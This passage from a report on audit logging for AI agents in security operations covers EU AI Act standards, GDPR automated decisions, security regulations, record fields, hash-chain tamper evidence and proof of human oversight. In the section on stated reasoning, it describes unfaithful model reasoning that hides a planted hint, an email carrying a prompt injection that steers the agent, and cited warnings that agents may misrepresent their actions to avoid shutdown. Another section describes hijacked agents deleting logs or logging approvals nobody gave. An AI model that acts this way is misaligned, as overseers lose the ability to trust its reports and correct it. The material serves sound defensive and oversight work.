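The Act's articles leave much of the detail to technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only the quality management standard had come out by then.

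The draft standard on record-keeping is prEN 18229-1. According to its entry from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026 and is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027. If that forecast holds, providers will have about six months to apply the standard before the first high-risk duties begin.

The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, how a system was functioning. An authority or the provider should be able to use the reconstruction to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. These checks concern product safety, so a log could show that the assistant ran the right version at 02:40 without showing why the analyst agreed with it.

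Under the draft, the provider chooses a level of traceability based on the potential harm. If that harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify and trace it, which may be longer than the six months specified in the Act.

Human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. VDE's article from February 2026 still placed logging, transparency and oversight together in part 1, so older compliance plans may cite the wrong document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of the oversight draft, published on 7 August. It has clauses on how quickly people must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overloaded reviewers. It also covers testing for automation bias and the functions for overriding an output, reversing it and moving to a safe state. It includes retrospective review as a category of oversight,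 alongside continuous monitoring and intervention after an alert. Both documents remain drafts, so nobody can yet claim certified compliance with a final version.

### When suspending an account is an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies today, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22, in its 2016 wording, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object first.

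When the agent suspends the employee's account without asking anyone, it clearly makes a solely automated decision, but it is less clear whether the effect is serious enough to meet the test. Losing access to work systems for four hours at night is annoying, but probably not comparable to a legal effect. The effect would be more serious if a freelancer who receives all her work through the account lost access for two weeks, or if a suspension stopped a bank's customer from paying rent or automatically started a dismissal procedure. A security team that protects both customers' and employees' accounts should therefore assess the two groups separately.

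Article 22 allows such decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees can rarely refuse freely. Recital 71 mentions laws that authorise automated decisions to keep a service secure and reliable, but a general legal duty to have good security may not authorise this kind of decision. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If an account is locked at night, someone who can restore it must be reachable by phone at that hour.

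Adding an analyst removes the suspension from Article 22 only if the analyst contributes to the decision. The Court of Justice's judgment of 7 December 2023 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and the agency argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The referring court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

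The judgment concerned credit, and the Court did not define "strongly". The reasoning extends fairly naturally to an outside monitoring company whose assistant marks accounts as compromised, if its clients suspend almost every marked account without further checks. The marking could then be the decision, and the monitoring company could be responsible for it. Where the same company runs the assistant and employs the analyst, the simpler question is whether the analyst made a real decision or only passed one on. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach in April 2023, when it found that Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud was automated because the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

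A high approval rate doesn't show whether analysts are checking. It is more useful to have evidence of what an analyst did, such as calling the employee's manager or asking the finance team about the payment run, which is a legal reason to record her checks as well as her final decision. Where Article 22 does apply, people also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, which is hard to provide months later if nobody kept the assistant's reasons.

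### Security rules that apply with or without AI

Several security rules require records without mentioning AI. In the EU, these include NIS2, the main cybersecurity directive, and DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the financial sector. A 2024 implementing regulation spells out NIS2's requirements for digital service companies. Another example is the cybersecurity rule from New York's financial regulator. NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a family of controls for audit logs.

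| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | Records it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Law, through each member state's legislation | Mainly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | General duties on incident handling and access control; for a significant incident, a first report within 24 hours, a fuller one within 72 hours and a final one within a month |
| Regulation 2024/2690, under NIS2 | Law | Cloud, data-centre and managed security companies, among others | Incident response activities and, where appropriate, account changes, administrators' actions, security-tool logs and the stopping of logs |
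| DORA | Law | Banks, insurers, investment firms and other EU financial entities | All technology incidents and significant cyber threats; changes to systems and security settings |
| New York's 23 NYCRR 500 | Law | Companies licensed by the state's financial regulator, with exemptions for small ones | Audit trails for detecting and responding to serious cyber events, kept for at least three years |
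| NIST SP 800-53 | Standard; mandatory for US federal agencies, otherwise voluntary unless a contract requires it | Any organisation that adopts it | Events that the organisation selects, protected from alteration and kept for a period it sets |

The power company in the first test therefore has no duties under the AI Act for its triage assistant, but it still has duties under its country's NIS2 law. If it hires an outside SOC, the more detailed regulation applies directly to that firm because it is a managed security service provider.

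These rules depend on what happened, so they also apply to an agent's actions. A log that must record account changes must record the suspension whether the analyst or the agent carried it out. NIST's control on non-repudiation, which means being able to prove who did something, expressly includes a process acting on behalf of an individual. If the agent suspended accounts under the analyst's own login, it would be very difficult to prove which of them had acted.

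Because of the same feature, a log of account changes omits any recommended suspension that the analyst refuses, since the account doesn't change. The log therefore lacks the best evidence that anyone was checking the recommendations.

### Nine decisions and their records

The table below applies these rules to nine decisions. "Compelled" means a law requires the organisations it covers to keep the record, and "prudent" means an organisation has good reason to keep one anyway. "Digital providers" are the companies covered by Regulation 2024/2690. For a software firm outside all these laws, every record in the table is prudent unless a contract it has signed requires it.

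| Decision | Record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Prudent; in effect compelled for digital providers | They must assess suspicious events against criteria set in advance, which is hard to show without a record |
| Lowering an alert's severity | Prudent; compelled at EU financial firms once the event is an incident | DORA requires them to log incidents and classify them by priority and severity; elsewhere, a lower rating may mean that nobody opens the alert |
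| Containment | Compelled for digital providers; EU financial firms must record the incident | People need to know what to undo, and why someone lost access |
| Granting or removing access | Compelled for digital providers and EU financial firms | An intruder's new account looks like any other unless there is a record of who authorised it |
| Changing a detection rule | Compelled at EU financial firms if it alters a system or security setting; prudent elsewhere | One change can hide thousands of later events |
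| Accepting a vulnerability (leaving a known weakness unfixed) | Compelled for digital providers | They must document why it needs no remedy; after a break-in, others will ask the same question |
| Deleting logs | Compelled in part | Digital providers and EU financial firms must protect logs from unauthorised deletion; a record separates routine disposal from a cover-up |
| Opening an insider case | Compelled in part | The GDPR requires an employer to be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully; the AI Act's log duty will probably apply from December 2027 |
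| Judging whether a breach must be reported | Compelled for personal data breaches | The GDPR requires documentation of every such breach, including those the company need not report |

If an intruder read the employee's mail but the company decides that this poses no real risk to anyone, it may not have to notify the data protection authority, but it still has to document the breach, its effects and the response. The duty to document doesn't clearly cover a conclusion that no breach happened, but a short written reason will be useful if that conclusion turns out to be wrong.

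"Compelled" here refers to the decision itself. Very few of these rules require a record that an AI took part. The AI Act will require one indirectly, through the automatic logs of high-risk systems, and the GDPR gives companies a strong reason to keep one when they have to prove that a person made the decision. Otherwise, recording the AI's part is prudent but optional.

There is a strong practical case for recording AI involvement. Suppose a vendor announces that its assistant misread time zones for two weeks and treated night-time sign-ins as daytime ones. If the assistant closed 2,900 alerts a day, 40,600 closures are in doubt. A company that recorded which alerts the assistant closed, and on what evidence, can pick out the closures that depended on the time of a sign-in and recheck perhaps a few hundred. If its records said only "closed as benign", it would have to recheck all of them,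 along with those its analysts closed by hand, or accept the risk that some were wrong.

### Closed alerts and suppressed detections

A wrongly closed alert prompts no complaint, unlike an employee lockout, so the record of the closure may be the only way to find the mistake later.

Suppose the company discovers in October that someone has been reading its mail since March. The investigator finds the first foreign sign-in and wants to know why nobody reacted. The sign-in logs may never have reached the SOC, a rule may have suppressed the detection, or the assistant may have closed an alert. The company would fix the first problem by connecting the missing logs, the second by correcting the rule, and the third by removing the assistant's authority to close such alerts. Without records of closures and suppressions, the investigator can't tell which of the three happened.

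A suppressed detection leaves less of a record than a closed alert because it never becomes a case. If an agent adds a rule in February that ignores sign-ins from a hotel chain's network, a sign-in from that network in March produces no alert, recommendation or approval request. The rule change was the only decision anyone made, so it needs its own record, with a reason and preferably an expiry date. The team should also regularly count the sign-ins the rule hides and review the rule if the number rises sharply, for example from six in its first week to 900 in its tenth.

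The definition of an event in the draft European standard on logging includes an expected change that does not occur. For a SOC, that could be a server that normally produces 400 alerts a day and suddenly produces none, or a high-severity alert that never reached an analyst.

Retention matters more for these records than for records of visible actions. Someone will probably contest a wrong suspension within days, but a wrongly closed alert may matter only once the intruder does damage. If the record of an alert closed in March were kept for only six months, it would be gone before the October investigation began. New York's three-year retention period would cover it.

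These records can also hurt the company that keeps them. Under the GDPR, a company has 72 hours to notify the authority after becoming aware of a breach, and a regulator might argue that the evidence in the March alert should have been enough to make the company aware. It is unsettled whether a company becomes aware of something that only its AI assistant examined. But if the company deleted the closure records, the underlying sign-in would remain in other logs, and the company would be unable to show that it had assessed the event.

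### A scale of AI involvement

A team needs a fixed set of terms to record the AI's part consistently. This report uses its own five-step scale, shown below, which has no official standing. The scale describes what happened in one decision, while the autonomy levels that Mohsin and colleagues propose describe how a system is set up.

| Step | The AI's part in the decision | The 02:40 suspension |
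|---|---|---|
| None | No AI output reached the person who decided | The analyst reads the raw logs and suspends the account |
| Informed | The AI supplied or summarised evidence but proposed no answer | The assistant lists the new device and the empty calendar; the analyst decides |
| Recommended | The AI proposed an answer; a person decided and carried it out | The assistant proposes suspension; the analyst agrees and does it herself |
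| Executed after approval | The AI acted after a person approved this particular action | The analyst approves, and the agent suspends the account |
| Executed alone | The AI acted, and nobody approved this particular action | The agent suspends the account; the analyst may learn of it later |

Each decision gets the highest step that applies. Advance approval of a whole class of actions counts as "executed alone", because nobody considered the individual employee. The step is also "executed alone" if a second model gives the approval or if the suspension goes ahead after an approval request times out. If the analyst shortens the suspension before approving it, the step is "executed after approval", with her change noted.

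Distinguishing "informed" from "recommended" takes some judgement. A summary headed "Compromised account" proposes an answer even without a "suspend" button. Ranking is harder to classify. When the assistant places an alert near the top of the queue, an analyst sees it and decides, so the ranking is at most a recommendation. But if it places an alert so low that nobody ever opens it, the AI has in practice made the decision alone. Teams that let unread alerts expire should record them as decisions made by the AI alone.

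The log also needs an entry when an analyst rejects the assistant's recommendation. If the assistant proposes suspending an account and the analyst leaves it open, her decision belongs under "recommended", with the assistant's proposal beside it.

The steps don't measure how much the AI influenced the result. An analyst who copies every recommendation and one who investigates each case for ten minutes both produce entries marked "recommended". After the SCHUFA ruling, a court could treat the first analyst's decisions as automated. A high-risk system also remains subject to the AI Act at a lower step.

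One incident usually produces several entries. On the night of the sign-in, the agent isolates the laptop within its preset limits, which is recorded as "executed alone". It suspends the account after the analyst agrees, which is recorded as "executed after approval". In the morning, the company's privacy officer reads the assistant's summary of which mailboxes the intruder opened and decides that the company must notify the data protection authority. That decision is recorded as "informed", and if the summary left out a mailbox, the next investigator can use the entry to see where to look.

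## What an audit record contains and how it is protected

If the employee complains about the lockout a month later, someone who was not present at 02:40 has to work out from the logs what the assistant saw, what it proposed and why the analyst agreed. Such logs have no widely adopted format. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety research, list traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but add that the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

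### The record of the 02:40 suspension

Surapani and colleagues list seven things to log for each tool call: its purpose, the authority it relied on, its inputs, its outputs, the chain of delegation at that moment, the policy decision, and links to whatever caused it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a design for tamper-evident agent logs, has a similar list of eight, including the versions of the agent's code and tools and the approval prompt that the person saw. Neither list includes the reviewer's reason or a later reversal, so the invented record below adds both. In this version of the night's events, the employee really is travelling.

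| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Proposed 02:44:07, approved 02:50:31, executed 02:50:33, all UTC | In what order did things happen? |
| Case number | INC-2047 | Which other records belong to this decision? |
| Agent identity | triage-agent-03, using its own account | Which agent acted? |
| Trigger and responsible person | Alert 77120 (sign-in from a new country); the head of incident response owns the agent | What started the work, and who answers for it? |
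| Model and configuration | Model version, instruction file 14, tool list 6, policy 22, hash of the agent's memory | Which version of the system made the proposal? |
| Instruction | Investigate the alert; propose containment if the account appears compromised | What was the agent supposed to do? |
| Evidence retrieved | Sign-in history, a calendar with no trip, a log entry for an unfamiliar program at 15:12; a link and a hash for each | What information did the agent have? |
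| Tool calls | Sign-ins for account 48213, last 90 days; calendar, 1–7 March; programs started on laptop LT-0932, last 24 hours | How did the agent get that information, and where did it not look? |
| Proposed action | Suspend account 48213 and end its sessions, for up to four hours | What exactly did the agent ask to do? |
| Policy result | Approval required under rule 12, because finance flagged a payment run | Why did a person have to decide? |
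| What the reviewer saw | Saved copy of the approval screen | What did the analyst know when she decided? |
| Decision and reason | Approved by analyst 117: "New device and unknown program. Finance on-call confirms the payment run can wait until 07:00." | Who decided, and on what grounds? |
| Execution result | Account suspended; a separate check found two sessions ended | Did the approved action take effect? |
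| Reversal | Access restored at 04:12 by analyst 122 after the help desk verified the employee; marked as a false alarm | Did anyone undo the action, and why? |

The instruction field contains the purpose that Surapani and colleagues want recorded. The agent's identity, the responsible person and the policy result together show the authority. The record should also state where the decision falls on the scale of AI involvement, which here is "executed after approval".

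An investigator needs the evidence and the tool calls together to find the cause of a mistake. Suppose the employee did enter her trip in the calendar. If the agent searched the wrong week, the tool call will show the wrong dates. If it searched the right week and the result included the trip, the model misread its evidence. If the calendar was empty when the agent looked, the employee added the trip later and the agent made no mistake. Each case needs a different fix, but an investigator could not tell them apart from a record that said only "no travel found".

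The record also keeps the approval screen as the analyst saw it. A screen rebuilt a month later from current data might show a calendar entry that wasn't there at 02:50, which would make the analyst look careless.

The configuration field has to include anything that can change the agent's behavior from one run to the next. According to Microsoft, for example, some Security Copilot agents store feedback in a memory that affects later runs, and administrators can view, edit and delete that memory. If an administrator corrects the memory after a mistake, nobody can tell what it contained at the time unless a copy exists elsewhere. The hash in the record can only confirm whether a surviving copy matches the memory the agent used.

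A digital signature from the analyst's account would strengthen the decision field, but even with more cryptography it could not prove what the analyst intended. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proving that the holder of a key approved something from proving that this person understood and intended the effect. The distinction matters most when someone approves a broad goal such as "contain the incident", because the model then chooses the specific action. An approval to suspend account 48213 for four hours leaves much less room for dispute about what the analyst intended.

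Software stores the record as several entries, adding each one as the event occurs, and displays them together. The record can't be written all at once because the approval doesn't exist when the agent makes its proposal, and the reversal happens more than an hour later. To correct a mistake, someone adds a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged, because if old entries could be edited, someone could hide what happened.

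Separate fields also make the log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent logs, then compared text searches with searches of structured fields. A text search for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A similar search for a delegated action returned 13, again with one relevant. The structured searches returned only the relevant entry both times. The researchers wrote the queries themselves. They also compared their format with plain text logs, so a company that already has a well-organised SIEM would gain less.

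### Linking records across systems

The 02:40 decision leaves entries in the SIEM, the agent's own log, the approval gate, the identity system and the help desk's tickets. An investigator can collect them with one search only if every system stores the same case number, and an identity system may have no field for the SOC's case number. Without that number, the investigator has to match entries by account and time, which becomes unreliable when the agent handles several cases in the same minute.

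A case number shows that records belong together but not who gave whom authority to act. For that, each entry needs a link to the entry that authorised it. In the running example, the chain could look like this:

1. The head of incident response authorises triage-agent-03 to investigate sign-in alerts and propose containment, until 30 June.
2. Alert 77120 starts the agent at 02:41.
3. The agent asks a second agent, calendar-reader-01, to read one employee's calendar for one week. This permission expires after five minutes.
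4. The second agent queries the calendar.

An investigator who starts from the calendar query can follow the links back to the head of incident response. The web standards body W3C published a vocabulary for such links in 2013, which includes a relation called "actedOnBehalfOf". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want software to prevent agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

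Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls in which every credential is valid but the call cannot be traced to a task that a person authorised. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls without a valid credential, because calls with valid credentials pass every check and look legitimate. The gap can occur without an attack. If triage-agent-03 shortens its task to "read this calendar" when it passes the work on, the second agent's log will show a permitted search but not the reason for it.

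Reconstructing an agent's action can require matching entries across several logs, as a test on Microsoft's systems shows. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a May 2026 article for the security company Red Canary, Graeber had an agent email an outside address on behalf of a signed-in user. The mail log recorded the agent's ID and the user's name, but the network address in it belonged to Microsoft. Graeber used a token ID and a request ID to find the matching entry in a second log, which held the true address. He then used the token ID to find the agent's name and permissions in a third log. A fourth log recorded that, 21 minutes before the email went out, the user had agreed to let the agent act for him.

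None of the three logs of the email contains the instruction that made the agent send it. Microsoft also provides no field for whether an agent acted independently or for a user. Graeber had to infer this from two other fields after reproducing each kind of sign-in and comparing the logs. An investigator who hadn't done those experiments could easily get this distinction wrong.

Even so, the mail log identified both the agent and the user. A log often can't do this if the agent signs in with a person's account. Microsoft offers two ways to run a Security Copilot agent. One creates a dedicated identity for the agent, but is currently available only for agents that Microsoft built. The other connects the agent to an existing user account, whose access it inherits. A company's own agent would therefore run under a user account. Some agents need both, including the one that writes Microsoft's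 threat intelligence briefings.

If triage-agent-03 used the night analyst's account, the identity system could record only that she suspended the employee. Her name might also appear as both proposer and approver, so the team could no longer use the log to prove that two parties took part. The team also couldn't count the agent's mistakes separately from hers. Software that learns her normal behaviour would learn the agent's too, making it harder to notice an intruder using her account. Before relying on such a set-up, a team can have the agent make one harmless change and check which name each log shows.

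### What Microsoft Security Copilot records

According to Microsoft's documentation, Security Copilot splits its records between two parts of Purview, the company's compliance product. The Purview audit log contains administrator events, such as changes to agents, their triggers, plugins and data-sharing settings. It also contains activity metadata, such as who entered a prompt and when. The text of prompts and responses is available only through Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) for AI, a separate Purview tool that requires its own policies and permissions.

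A company may have neither kind of record. A security administrator has to turn on sharing of audit data with Purview, and can turn it off again. Microsoft's general page on Copilot auditing describes logging as automatic once an organisation has enabled auditing, so a team that reads only that page may assume that Security Copilot is already covered. It is safer to check the setting, then enter a test prompt and look for it in both places. An alert for changes to the setting would also be useful.

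The table compares the fields on Microsoft's general page with the record of the 02:40 suspension. The page lists only some of the common fields, so an actual record may contain more.

| Part of the 02:40 record | What Microsoft documents |
|---|---|
| Time and user | Recorded |
| Agent identity | The agent's ID, name and version |
| Model and configuration | Model name, version and publisher; plugins and their versions |
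| Instruction and response | Message IDs in the audit log; text only through DSPM for AI |
| Evidence retrieved | References to the files, emails and other resources accessed |
| Tool calls | Whether the assistant read, created or modified a resource; no search parameters listed |
| Policy result | Details when a policy blocked or restricted access to a resource |
| What the reviewer saw | No field listed |
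| Decision and reason | No field listed |
| Execution result | Success or failure for each resource |
| Reversal | No field listed |

Some of these fields are not in the 02:40 record. Microsoft's records can flag a prompt that tries to get around the assistant's restrictions, and can flag a document in which software detected prompt injection. These flags would help an investigator who suspects that an attacker steered the assistant.

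The list lacks the fields about human review. Microsoft defines a Security Copilot agent as one whose actions require "an appropriate user or administrator approval", but an investigator would have to look elsewhere to find out who gave that approval and why. The suspension should appear in the identity system's log. The analyst's reason and a copy of her screen will be available only if the company's approval gate or case software saves them.

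A documented field can also be empty. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes two sample records from December 2023. The model details are blank in the Word record, and the Bing record has a model name but no version. Newer Security Copilot records may be more complete, but a company should inspect a few of its own before promising an auditor that it can identify the model version behind each decision.

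The audit log keeps Security Copilot's records for 180 days by default, a few days short of the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. Companies can extend this with retention policies. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that Purview now also records when administrators publish, update or remove Copilot agents, and keeps these records for up to 365 days with the more expensive E5 licence. Microsoft charges extra for each audit record from other vendors' AI assistants.

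A post on Microsoft Tech Community describes how these events can also be sent to Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. A company can combine them there with its identity logs and its own approval records, and keep them longer.

### The model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to monitor this reasoning as well as the agent's prompts, tool calls and actions. If triage-agent-03 wrote "The device is new and there is no travel in the calendar, so the account is probably compromised", an investigator might take that as the reason for the suspension.

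A model's written reasoning isn't reliable evidence of what caused its action. Researchers have tested this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that suggests a particular answer. Models often change their answer to match the hint, then give other reasons for it without mentioning the hint. This basic finding has held up across several kinds of model, though the results differ between models and tasks. Written reasoning tends to be more informative when the problem is too hard to solve without working through the steps.

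In security work, an attacker may supply the hint, for example by planting the sentence "accounts with this device type are always compromised" in an email the agent reads. The agent might then cite only the new device and the empty calendar in its reasoning. The list of retrieved evidence would still include the email, because the software around the agent records what the agent reads.

The joint guidance supports this cautious use. It warns that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. It also recommends flagging differences between what an agent says it will do and what it does, which is possible even if the agent's reasoning isn't true.

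Bindschaedler and colleagues record only the action the model proposed and leave out its reasoning. They argue that reasoning varies between providers and model versions, raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and may be barred from logging by some providers' contracts. Those are good reasons to keep it out of the permanent record, but a security team that discarded it immediately would lose a useful lead. A reasonable compromise is to store it separately for a shorter time, labelled as the model's own account.

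A team can test what caused a proposal by running the case again with one piece of evidence removed. The agencies note that an agent can respond differently to identical prompts, so a single repeat proves little. If the agent proposes suspension in 19 of 20 runs with the original evidence but in only 4 of 20 without the log entry for the unfamiliar program, that entry evidently influenced the proposal, regardless of the reasoning the agent gave. This test is possible only if the record preserves the instruction, the evidence and the configuration, and the provider still offers the same model version.

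### How a hash chain reveals changes

A record is useful as evidence only if people can tell whether someone has changed it. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, like the digest that ties an approval to an exact action. In a chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || record(i))

H is the hash function, and the two vertical bars mean that the software joins the previous hash and the new record end to end before applying H. The first record has no previous hash, so it uses a fixed starting value. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters, but the invented hashes below have only four.

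Suppose the analyst regrets approving the suspension and gets access to the log. She changes "approves" to "refuses" in the second record, so that the agent appears to have ignored her.

| | Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes suspending account 48213 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Analyst approves (changed to "refuses") | a94b | 31f7 |
| 3 | Account 48213 suspended | e02d | 5b88 |

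If she changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 31f7, but the log still contains a94b. If she replaces a94b with 31f7, the third hash no longer matches, because e02d was calculated from a94b. To hide the change, she has to recalculate every later hash as well. A computer can do this in almost no time because the function is public and uses no secret key, and the altered log is then consistent throughout.

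The only remaining difference is that the log now ends in 5b88 instead of e02d. Someone who received e02d before the change can prove that the log is not the original. The latest hash must therefore go to someone the log's administrators don't control, such as an outside auditor, a timestamping service or a separate team with its own passwords. The holder learns nothing about the employee from those few characters.

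The more often the company sends the hash to the outside holder, the less of the log an intruder could rewrite unnoticed. If the company sends it every hour on the hour and the analyst makes her change at 02:55, the holder's latest hash is from 02:00. The whole case was logged after that, so that hash doesn't protect it.

Harmless differences in how a record is written can also break a chain. If two programs save the same record with its fields in a different order or a number written differently, the hashes won't match. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid these false alarms by converting every record to a format that allows only one way of writing it.

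### Tests of Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder, built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, adds two layers to a hash chain. It groups records into batches, typically of 100, and combines the hashes in each batch pair by pair until one remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an auditor verify that a record belongs to a batch of 100 using about seven hashes, without seeing the other records. The software then writes a hash for each batch to a public blockchain, a shared database that no single company can rewrite, in a step the researchers call anchoring.

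They simulated a log of 10,000 events and tampered with it in four ways, each at ten positions.

| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a different version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

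The 90% detection rate reflects the researchers' deliberate choice to make the final record one of the ten positions they tested. The chain missed only changes to that record, because no later record exists to expose them. In a log of 10,000 events, a change at a random position has a 0.01% chance of hitting the final record. However, an intruder wouldn't choose at random, and would often want to hide the latest entry.

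Batching closed this gap in the test, where the 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches. A working log usually ends in an unfinished batch, whose records don't yet have this protection.

The last row of the table is the most important for a company that might be accused of altering its own log. When the analyst recalculates every hash after her change, she creates a second version of the log. Both versions are internally consistent, so neither the chain nor the batches can show which came first. Only the anchored hashes revealed the false version in the tests.

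The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds to record each event, which is negligible next to the time an agent needs to query a log. Each record took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. The researchers also replayed 38 events from a real coding agent and found a similar pattern, with shorter delays. They ran each tampering test only once, on simulated data, and didn't compare the system with an established alternative.

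The cost of anchoring depends on the blockchain. The researchers estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. For a SOC with 3,000 alerts a day and, say, 20 recorded events per alert, the cost would be about $4,100 or $1.40 a day, respectively. A batch would fill roughly every two and a half minutes, so an intruder would have very few unanchored records to rewrite.

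Most SOCs don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves think a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. If two companies have agreed on an auditor in advance, they think a timestamping service or a shared public log may be simpler and cheaper. Public anchoring is useful when parties who trust no common intermediary are in a dispute, for instance a company and its outside SOC after an agent's mistake stops production.

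### Unlogged events and false records

A hash chain protects only the records it contains. If the agent suspends a second account through a connection that the recorder doesn't monitor, no record exists and every hash still matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't promise completeness. Their system can detect a missing batch, but not an event that someone kept out of a batch before it closed. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which program it is running, which would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built this.

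A hash chain also preserves false records. If an intruder approves the suspension from the analyst's unlocked computer, the log will permanently show that she approved it. If an intruder takes over the machine that writes the log, nobody can trust new entries, and the hashes held elsewhere protect only what the machine recorded before the takeover.

In one scenario from the joint guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems and email. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, then changes contracts and approves payments. Because the trusted agent appears to have done all this, the audit log looks legitimate, which delays detection.

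The agencies therefore recommend keeping agents in isolated environments without write access to logs, so that a hijacked agent can't delete the record of its actions or log an approval that nobody gave. The approval gate, the tools and the other systems the agent uses have to do the recording instead. An agent can still produce a summary, which the software stores as the agent's statement.

An agent without write access may cause another program to delete records, so the agencies' rule that a person must review every request to delete logs still matters. The reviewer should be someone other than the person whose actions the logs describe. For routine disposal, the company should record what it deleted and under which retention rule.

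A company needs a second source to find events missing from its audit trail. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. For example, software could count the suspensions that the identity system attributes to triage-agent-03 each morning and compare them with the audit trail. If the identity system shows five and the audit trail shows four, one suspension bypassed the recorder. The comparison works only if the agent has its own identity and different people administer the two systems. It works better for actions than for closed alerts, which may leave no trace outside the SOC's software.

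### Log volume, personal data and secrets

The agencies warn that agents' long reasoning and large amounts of context produce very large logs, much of which is repetitive or useless for oversight. The structured records add little to this volume. At 512 bytes each, the 60,000 daily events of the SOC described above take up about 31 megabytes a day, or 11 gigabytes a year. If each investigation also retrieves two megabytes of evidence, full copies of that evidence take up about 6 gigabytes a day, or 2.2 terabytes a year.

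Surapani and colleagues discuss keeping full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. Closed alerts need more than a summary. For each one, a SOC could keep the searches and their parameters, the few log lines the verdict was based on, and links to everything else. Those links are useful only while the source logs exist. If the company keeps audit records for three years but sign-in logs for 90 days, most links will point to deleted logs, and a hash can't restore the missing data.

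Much of the material in an audit record is personal. The record of one suspension contains an employee's sign-in history, a week of her calendar and a list of programs on her laptop. Some of it may be secret, because analysts paste passwords into prompts and searches of server logs can return access keys. Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete log becomes a valuable target for attackers. An intruder who steals it may learn which accounts exist, how the company investigates them and which kinds of action need no approval.

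Software should remove passwords and keys before it writes a record, because if they are removed later, copies may already be in the SIEM and its backups. The company should also replace any password that does reach a log. Removing names and account numbers would make it impossible to link records. A consistent code for each employee can replace them and keep the links, and if only a few people can match codes to employees, not every analyst will see whose account it was.

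Privacy law can require a company to delete personal data, but removing a record breaks the hash chain that protects a log from tampering. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this problem by putting only hashes and basic details, such as the time and the tool's name, into the chain. It encrypts the full content and stores it separately. If the company deletes the content, the intact chain still proves that an event took place.

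Each event has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. But the software derives these keys from a single batch key, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can read every record in the batch. Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, because the software can generate the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying the keys counts as deletion under the GDPR. The time and tool name in the chain might still point to a particular employee, especially if she was the only person suspended that night.

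## How an organisation shows that its oversight worked

An intact record of the 02:40 suspension can prove that an analyst approved it, but not that her review improved the decision. A company that tells an auditor or a customer "we have human oversight" is usually claiming that the control exists, that it operated, and that it was effective, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Existence, operation and effectiveness

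| Claim | Evidence from the 02:40 case | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | Rule 12 of the policy, the gate's configuration, a roster of authorised reviewers | Whether anyone used it |
| It operated | An approval at 02:50:31 and a matching suspension two seconds later; refused requests from the same month | Whether the decisions were any good |
| It was effective | Errors that reviewers caught in tests; the restored access at 04:12 | Whether the results hold for other actions and other nights |

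The control was in place and operated that night, but an innocent employee still lost her access for 81 minutes. The analyst had checked with finance and had reasonable grounds, so calling her approval a failure would be harsh, but it didn't catch the error. The reversal is better evidence that oversight worked, because it shows that the company could find and undo this particular mistake within that time.

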